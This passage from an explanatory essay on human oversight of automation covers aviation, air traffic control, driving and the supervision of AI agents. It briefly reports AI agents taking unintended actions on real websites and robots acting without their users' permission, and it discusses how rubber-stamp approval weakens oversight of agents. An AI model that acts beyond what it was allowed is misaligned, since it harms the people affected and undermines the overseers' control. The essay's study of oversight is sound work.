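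One participant said the robots had "acted and performed 100% on my decisions". This person may have approved of what the robots did, or may never have noticed that the robots had acted without permission. In the second case, a stop button would not have helped, because the person did not know there was anything to stop.

### Who gets the blame

A person who fails to stop the machine may also get the blame. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this role a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In her account, the operator closest to an automated system takes the blame for its failure, even if the operator had little control over what happened, and this protects the system's reputation. Pilots are especially exposed because the law makes the pilot in command responsible for the whole flight.

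Some experimental evidence suggests that people shift responsibility towards the human in a human-AI team. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments in which about 1,800 people considered a mistake by a two-member bank lending team, such as discriminating against applicants. One member was always a person, and the other was either a person or an AI. The cases did not show who was at fault. Participants rated the first member's responsibility on a 100-point scale.

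The ratings were 7 to 14 points higher when the teammate was an AI, even when participants imagined being the human member. In the first experiment, they gave themselves an average of 47.8 points with an AI teammate and 40.8 with a human one. The researchers suggest that people see AI as less autonomous, and so look to the human as the one who could have decided otherwise.

Earlier studies found that people readily blame an AI for its errors. Nyilasy and colleagues think their results differ because those studies mostly treated the person and the AI as separate, not as a team. Their participants also judged imaginary paperwork errors, which are very different from a pilot pulling on a sidestick. But their explanation suggests that a person with an override could be blamed for an error they had no time to stop. People generally blame someone less if that person had no control, but an off switch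 can make it look as if the person did have control. Researchers could test this by telling some participants that the operator had two seconds to respond and others that the operator had two minutes.

Blaming the operator is sometimes fair. Someone who ignores a clear warning, despite having several minutes to act and knowing which switch to use, had a real chance to prevent the harm. If such a person could never be at fault, putting them in charge would mean little. Supporters of this view could point to the Lion Air crew that stopped MCAS, which another crew was unable to do the next day.

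One success shows that stopping MCAS was possible, but not that every crew could reasonably be expected to do it. A better test would put many trained crews in a simulator with the same fault and all its warnings. If 95 out of 100 recovered, the other five might bear some blame. If 40 failed, blaming individuals would explain very little, and the designer and regulator should have known that their assumption was wrong. By this standard, it would be unfair to blame the Qantas crew.

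### What makes an intervention checkable

People can check an intervention only if they can see its cause. On the 737 MAX, a message could have shown that MCAS was lowering the nose because of the left sensor, with the right sensor's reading beside it. This would have helped pilots identify the source and judge whether the intervention was wrong. A one-line message would also take less attention than a panel of explanations.

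Pilots must also know how to stop the system and have practised doing so with the other alarms sounding. Ideally, stopping the system should not disable the controls they need to undo its effects, but the cutout switches did disable those controls.

Limiting the force of an intervention gives people more time. If the aircraft can safely lose a height *D* and the intervention makes it descend at a steady speed *v*, the time available is

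*T* = *D* ÷ *v*.

A crew with 1,000 feet to spare that needs 20 seconds for all the steps, including recovery, can cope with a descent of up to 50 feet per second. At 100 feet per second, it has only 10 seconds. A limit on the machine's interventions has to apply to their total effect, because repeated small movements can do as much harm as a single large one. But weak interventions are less useful when the machine is right, so designers can't make every intervention weak.

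Finally, the time available has to be long enough for ordinary crews under realistic conditions, and designers can establish this only by testing. Some useful systems will never meet this requirement. Auto-GCAS, for example, is designed to act too late for pilots to judge whether a recovery is necessary. For such systems, designers have to do the checking in advance. According to an ATSB safety notice (2011), Airbus did this after the Qantas accident by redesigning the calculation so that false data from any one of the three units could no longer affect it.

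## Do the same patterns appear outside the cockpit?

Pilots train for years, usually work in pairs, and can take the controls themselves. Air traffic controllers have comparable training but do not fly the aircraft. Most drivers have little training and no second crew member. People who direct AI agents have a follower that plans its own steps.

| Person | What the machine does | How the person checks it |
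|---|---|---|
| Air traffic controller | Proposes a way to keep two aircraft apart | Accepts, changes or rejects the proposal |
| Driver | Steers and controls the speed | Watches the road and takes over if necessary |
| User of an AI agent | Plans and carries out a task | Approves each action, or watches and interrupts |

The person is the leader in all three rows, because the person sets the goal and can overrule the machine.

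### Controllers and the advice they reject

Air traffic controllers have to notice when two aircraft are going to pass too close to each other, and then turn, climb or slow one of them. Programs can calculate these manoeuvres, but controllers don't always want them. One reason, according to *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026), is that optimisation programs often produce routes that are mathematically valid but look erratic to controllers, who also have to explain them to pilots in standard radio phrases.

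Westin (2017), in *Strategic Conformance*, tested whether controllers would accept advice more readily if it matched their own way of working. Sixteen controllers from Shannon in Ireland, including three trainees, first resolved conflicts by hand in two-minute simulated scenarios. Some weeks later they met the same conflicts again, disguised by rotating the map and renaming the exit points. This time a program appeared to suggest a solution, and the controller had 15 seconds to accept or reject it. Half of the suggestions were actually replays of the controller's own earlier solutions, and the other half were a colleague's different but workable solutions.

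Controllers accepted 75.0% of their own solutions and 56.6% of their colleagues', and they responded about a second faster to their own. Traffic level made almost as much difference to acceptance as the style of the solution. Controllers accepted 74.6% of suggestions in heavy traffic and 57.0% in light traffic.

Westin also compared management by consent with management by exception and found no difference. Controllers usually answered within five or six seconds, so what would happen without an answer rarely mattered.

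The results provide little evidence about how well controllers catch errors, because every suggestion was safe and the controllers had been told that it would solve the conflict. If controllers accept advice because it resembles their own work, they may also accept bad advice that does. Westin acknowledges that matching a person's style can raise acceptance and trust regardless of how well the system performs.

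Controllers may have accepted more advice in heavy traffic because, as Westin suggests, they were under time pressure and did not fully evaluate it. If so, they checked least when they were busiest. In the simulated descent into Los Angeles, this behavior in pilots was only an assumption. But help is also more useful in heavy traffic, so accepting more of it could be sensible.

#### Why controllers rejected their own solutions

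The oddest result is that controllers rejected 64 of the 256 suggestions that were their own. In *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, Westin, Borst and Hilburn looked for an explanation by having 14 Swedish controllers, nine of them trainees, each solve the same disguised conflict four times.

Ten of the 14 controllers solved the problem the same way every time by at least one of four measures, such as whether the aircraft they turned went behind the other one. But only three always turned the same aircraft to the right. Controllers seem to keep the same general approach while varying the details, so a controller may well reject a replay of their own earlier solution simply because they would choose a slightly different one today.

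Another possibility was prejudice against machines. The researchers told the five experienced controllers that some suggestions came from a human colleague and others from automation. These controllers accepted 19 of the 20 suggestions, which left too few rejections to compare the two sources. In questionnaires, they rated the supposedly human solutions as somewhat safer and more like their own, although the solutions were identical.

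Two participants said they had accepted suggestions they disagreed with. This is close to noticing an error and not correcting it, but a safe solution isn't an error just because the controller would have chosen a different one.

#### Advice that explains itself

The later experiments used a real program. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues recorded how controllers in Italy and Sweden solved conflicts, then gave them three kinds of advice. One followed the individual's preferences, another followed the group's, and the third came from a program that ignored both and optimised the route. The display showed the proposed heading alone, with a diagram of the headings that would cause a conflict, or with both the diagram and a written explanation. The analysis covered 32 controllers.

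Controllers did not consistently favour the personal advice. In one Italian scenario they agreed most with the optimised advice, and in one Swedish scenario they agreed least with it. The two optimised programs had different aims. The Italian one kept the aircraft about seven nautical miles apart, and the Swedish one about ten and a half. Controllers whose own preferred distance was closer to the program's generally responded better to it, so the safety margin may matter more to them than the overall style of a solution. The personal advice also only approximated each controller's own style. The researchers had six recorded solutions per person for each conflict, too few to train a stable model, so they inferred each controller's preferences from patterns in the recordings.

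Explanations had no significant overall effect on the controllers' responses, and the trend was towards less agreement. Westin and his co-authors think that a controller who can see exactly what distance the program is aiming for can also see that it is the wrong distance. This result is encouraging for checking, because an explanation is useful if it makes people disagree more often with advice they have good reason to dislike, even if it lowers the acceptance rate.

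Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, found more favourable responses. They showed 11 experienced controllers and 10 students in Toulouse either a program's best solution alone or the same solution with a heatmap of the other routes it had considered, good and bad. The heatmap lowered mental workload, measured from brain activity, and made both groups more willing to use the program. Like the pilots who preferred NASA's planning tools, these controllers may have liked a display without being better at spotting a bad recommendation.

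A different approach is to leave the solution to the controller. *Solution space path planning* (2026) reports that in 2024 the control centre in Maastricht introduced a display to support conflict resolution. Such displays show the range of safe solutions, and the controller chooses one. This resembles what Woods wanted from computer advisers. The controller has no finished answer to check, but somebody still has to trust that the range is right.

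#### When the program misses a conflict

Only one of the experiments with simulated traffic tested whether people caught a machine's errors. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, had 204 students manage the traffic for three half-hour sessions. For half the students, the automation resolved conflicts itself by sending one aircraft higher. For the rest, it only highlighted pairs of aircraft that were converging at the same height, and the student had to judge whether they would come too close. Both versions missed the same six of the 30 conflicts.

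The two groups caught similar shares of the conflicts the automation missed, but students whose automation normally did the whole job took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve them. This agrees with the meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues, in which people coped worse with a failure when the automation had been doing more. However, the students who had highlighting intervened more often between aircraft that were not in conflict.

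Students in the study were more likely to catch a conflict the automation had missed after reporting more trust in it than usual. Trust may therefore not always make people careless, although in an earlier experiment by the same group, more trust had meant slower responses. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that students who trust the automation more may have learned to predict what it will do, including where it will fail. Students were less likely to catch missed conflicts when their workload or fatigue was higher than usual.

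#### Measuring whether the controller is awake to the task

If people's attention fades when automation does everything, a machine could monitor their attention and hand back some work when it drops. *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation* (Di Flumeri, De Crescenzio and colleagues, 2019) tested this with 14 professional Italian air traffic controllers. In two 45-minute sessions, they supervised simulated traffic based on Munich airport while automation handled nearly everything. In one session, a program estimated their vigilance from scalp electrodes and, every five minutes, could switch to a mode in which they had to give instructions by hand and answer questions about the traffic.

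The controllers spent an average of 39% of the session in low vigilance with the adaptive system and 60% without it. The improvement is plausible, because keeping a modest part of the task also helped pilots stay alert. But the program used the same brain signal to decide when to switch and to score the result. It was also trained to detect low vigilance on the assumption that controllers were alert at the start of a dull 15-minute session and drowsy by the end. The brain-activity result would be more convincing if the controllers had also caught more planted errors.

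The cockpit findings mostly hold for air traffic controllers, but the risk is different. A pilot who neglects an autopilot may miss what it is doing, whereas a controller has to answer each suggestion and may accept it quickly without much thought. Controllers also depend on others to carry out their decisions, as at Überlingen, where the controller's instruction conflicted with one from TCAS.

### Drivers and the cameras that watch them

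Partial driving automation steers the car and controls its speed, while the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over at once. A pilot and an autopilot have the same roles. However, most drivers never take a test on how the system works, and they have no copilot whose job is to notice when they stop watching.

In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the person supervising it was looking at a phone. The NTSB's 2019 report linked the operator's inattention to automation complacency. Before the crash, Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one, and it rarely reviewed its recordings of operators.

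A second person in the car might not have noticed the pedestrian any sooner, just as Skitka's pairs of students did no better than individuals. But a second person could easily have noticed the phone, which is simpler to check because it requires no judgement about what the machine is doing.

Drivers also have much less time than most pilots. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies of how long people take to resume control. Drivers took longer if they were holding a device or doing a task that required looking away from the road. They were quicker in urgent situations and if they had experienced a takeover earlier in the experiment. The last result fits the evidence that people check automation better after they have seen it fail.

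At 120 kilometres an hour, a car covers about 33 metres a second, so a driver who takes three seconds to respond to an alarm travels 100 metres before doing anything. A partially automated car may give no alarm because it has not detected the problem. If the driver then needs two more seconds to notice it, the distance rises to about 167 metres. Experiments that begin with a request to take over leave out the time needed to notice the problem, so they can make supervision look easier than it is.

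Many cars now have a camera that follows the driver's eyes or head and sounds a warning if the driver looks away for too long. While the driver monitors the car, the car checks that the driver is still monitoring. Like other machine checkers, the camera has difficulty recognizing intent, so it may treat a driver who properly looks over a shoulder before changing lanes as inattentive.

A camera can detect when drivers aren't looking at the road. It is much less useful for detecting drivers who look at the road while thinking about something else and miss what is there. It also won't detect the problem when a driver sees a hazard but waits for the car to brake.

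Even catching drivers who look away is not easy in practice. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, rated the safeguards of 14 partial automation systems and gave 11 its lowest rating, "poor". The ratings covered features such as how a system monitors the driver and escalates warnings. They did not measure how many crashes a better camera would prevent, and carmakers may have improved their systems since.

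### People who direct AI agents

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out its own steps, such as editing files or using websites. It is still a follower, because a person gives it the goal and can stop it. But that person has less to check its work against than a captain using an autopilot. The captain can compare the altitude on the autopilot's panel with the clearance both pilots heard, while someone who asks an agent to repair a program has no list of correct steps and may have used the agent to avoid working them out.

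Users can require the agent to ask before each action (management by consent) or let it run and interrupt when something looks wrong (management by exception). Approving every action soon becomes tiring. If an agent takes 200 actions and the user thinks about each one for five seconds, approving them all takes about 17 minutes. A user who presses "approve" after one second saves most of that time but hardly checks anything.

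Anthropic's 2026 study of agent autonomy found that people do move away from approving each action. Experienced users of its coding agent were more likely than new users to let it work without step-by-step approval, but they also interrupted it more often, so they apparently hadn't just stopped paying attention. More interruptions don't necessarily mean more checking, though, because a user who approves every step can refuse a bad one and has less need to interrupt. The number of interruptions also leaves out errors that nobody noticed. To measure those, researchers would have to plant mistakes in an agent's work and count how many users caught them with and without step-by-step approval.

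Such mistakes are not hypothetical. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites.

#### Are good leaders of people also good leaders of agents?

Weidmann, Xu and Deming (2025), in *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents*, directly compared leading people with leading AI agents. Each of 249 people led six teams of three human followers and six teams of three AI followers. Each team had to solve a puzzle, such as finding out why a machine was faulty, and each member held clues that the others lacked. The leader questioned the followers and then gave the final answer.

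People who led human teams well also tended to lead AI teams well. The correlation between the two scores was 0.67, or 0.81 after the researchers corrected for measurement error. The corrected figure fell to 0.69 when they controlled for the leaders' individual abilities, including their own skill at the kind of puzzle the teams solved. Successful leaders of both kinds of team asked more questions and had more back-and-forth with their followers. Crew resource management similarly teaches that leaders must draw out what other members know.

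Leading human teams differed in some ways from leading AI teams. Leaders who expressed more positive emotion did better with human teams but not with AI teams. Some leaders also said the best human followers were better to work with, because they filtered the information and occasionally suggested how to approach the puzzle.

The result covers only part of supervising agents. These AI followers held information and answered questions, but didn't plan or carry out work of their own. The leader's job was to gather clues, so the experiment doesn't show that the same people would notice a follower's mistake. A captain who is excellent at asking for opinions can still miss that the autopilot is in the wrong mode.

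### Keeping a veto that means something

A person can keep the right to overrule a system while gradually losing the ability to do so. Jadad (2026), in *Leading Across the Spectrum of Human-AI Relationships*, calls one such arrangement a "Minotaur", in which AI drives the decision and people mainly supervise or handle exceptions. In a "Centaur", a person frames the problem and directs the work. One of Jadad's examples of a Minotaur is a hospital where an AI system sets the default order for treating patients and clinicians retain a limited power to change it. The organisation may still call this a human decision because a named person signs it off.

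This splits leadership between the clinician, who has final authority, and the AI system, which largely determines what there is to decide. Jadad's paper is a conceptual argument without data, so it doesn't show how often this happens. It would also be hard to detect from the number of vetoes. If clinicians overrule the system in one case out of 1,000, they may have stopped thinking about its decisions, or the system may be right in the other 999. A hospital could find out by having clinicians rank a sample of patients before they see the system's order, then checking which was right where the two rankings differed.

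Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, propose a way to organise oversight so that it does not all fall on the person at the screen. They divide it into three layers:

- **Real-time oversight** deals with single outputs. A radiologist corrects a mistake in an AI-written report on one patient.
- **Systemic oversight** looks for patterns over many cases. A developer notices that the system has become less accurate and retrains it.
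- **Compliance oversight** enforces laws and contracts. A hospital's compliance officer uses patient reports to require retraining.

The layers fit the evidence from aviation fairly well. Nobody on board Qantas Flight 72 could have stopped the first dive in time, but engineers could redesign the calculation afterwards. Similarly, when an agent takes hundreds of actions an hour, someone who reviews its records every week may find errors that its user had no realistic chance to catch. But the later layers act after some of the harm has occurred, so they are a poor substitute for real-time oversight where a single mistake could be fatal.

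Gaube and colleagues also insist that organisations must assign oversight to particular people, train them and give them the means to intervene. They warn against making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to prevent it, a double bind that Woods described four decades earlier. Gaube and colleagues' framework is a proposal, and they list how to evaluate it as future work.

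#### What European law asks of overseers

As Gaube and colleagues explain, Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems, to reduce the risks that remain after technical safeguards. Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its use. A system that ranks job applicants is normally high-risk, but a coding agent isn't high-risk merely because it plans its own steps. The Act largely leaves aircraft and cars to their own safety laws.

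Article 14 is mostly a duty on the companies that build these systems. They have to design them so that the overseer can, as far as is appropriate:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- stop it safely.

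A separate article requires the organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Under the original 2024 Act, the rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment were to apply from August 2, 2026, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices from August 2, 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than December 2027 and August 2028, respectively. Anyone who has to comply should check the dates in the version of the Act now in force.

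The list covers most of the steps a pilot needs to stop a mistaken intervention, but it sets no time limit. Unless regulators read the requirement for "effective" oversight strictly, a stop button would satisfy the wording even if an ordinary overseer needed 20 seconds to recognise the problem and the harm occurred within five. Awareness of automation bias may also achieve little by itself, since training about it only partly helped Skitka's students.

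The article goes further for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, although the law allows exceptions in areas such as policing and border control. Separate verification matters because a second person who already knows the first one's answer is a weaker check. But both people will usually start from the match the system proposed, so they could still make the same mistake.
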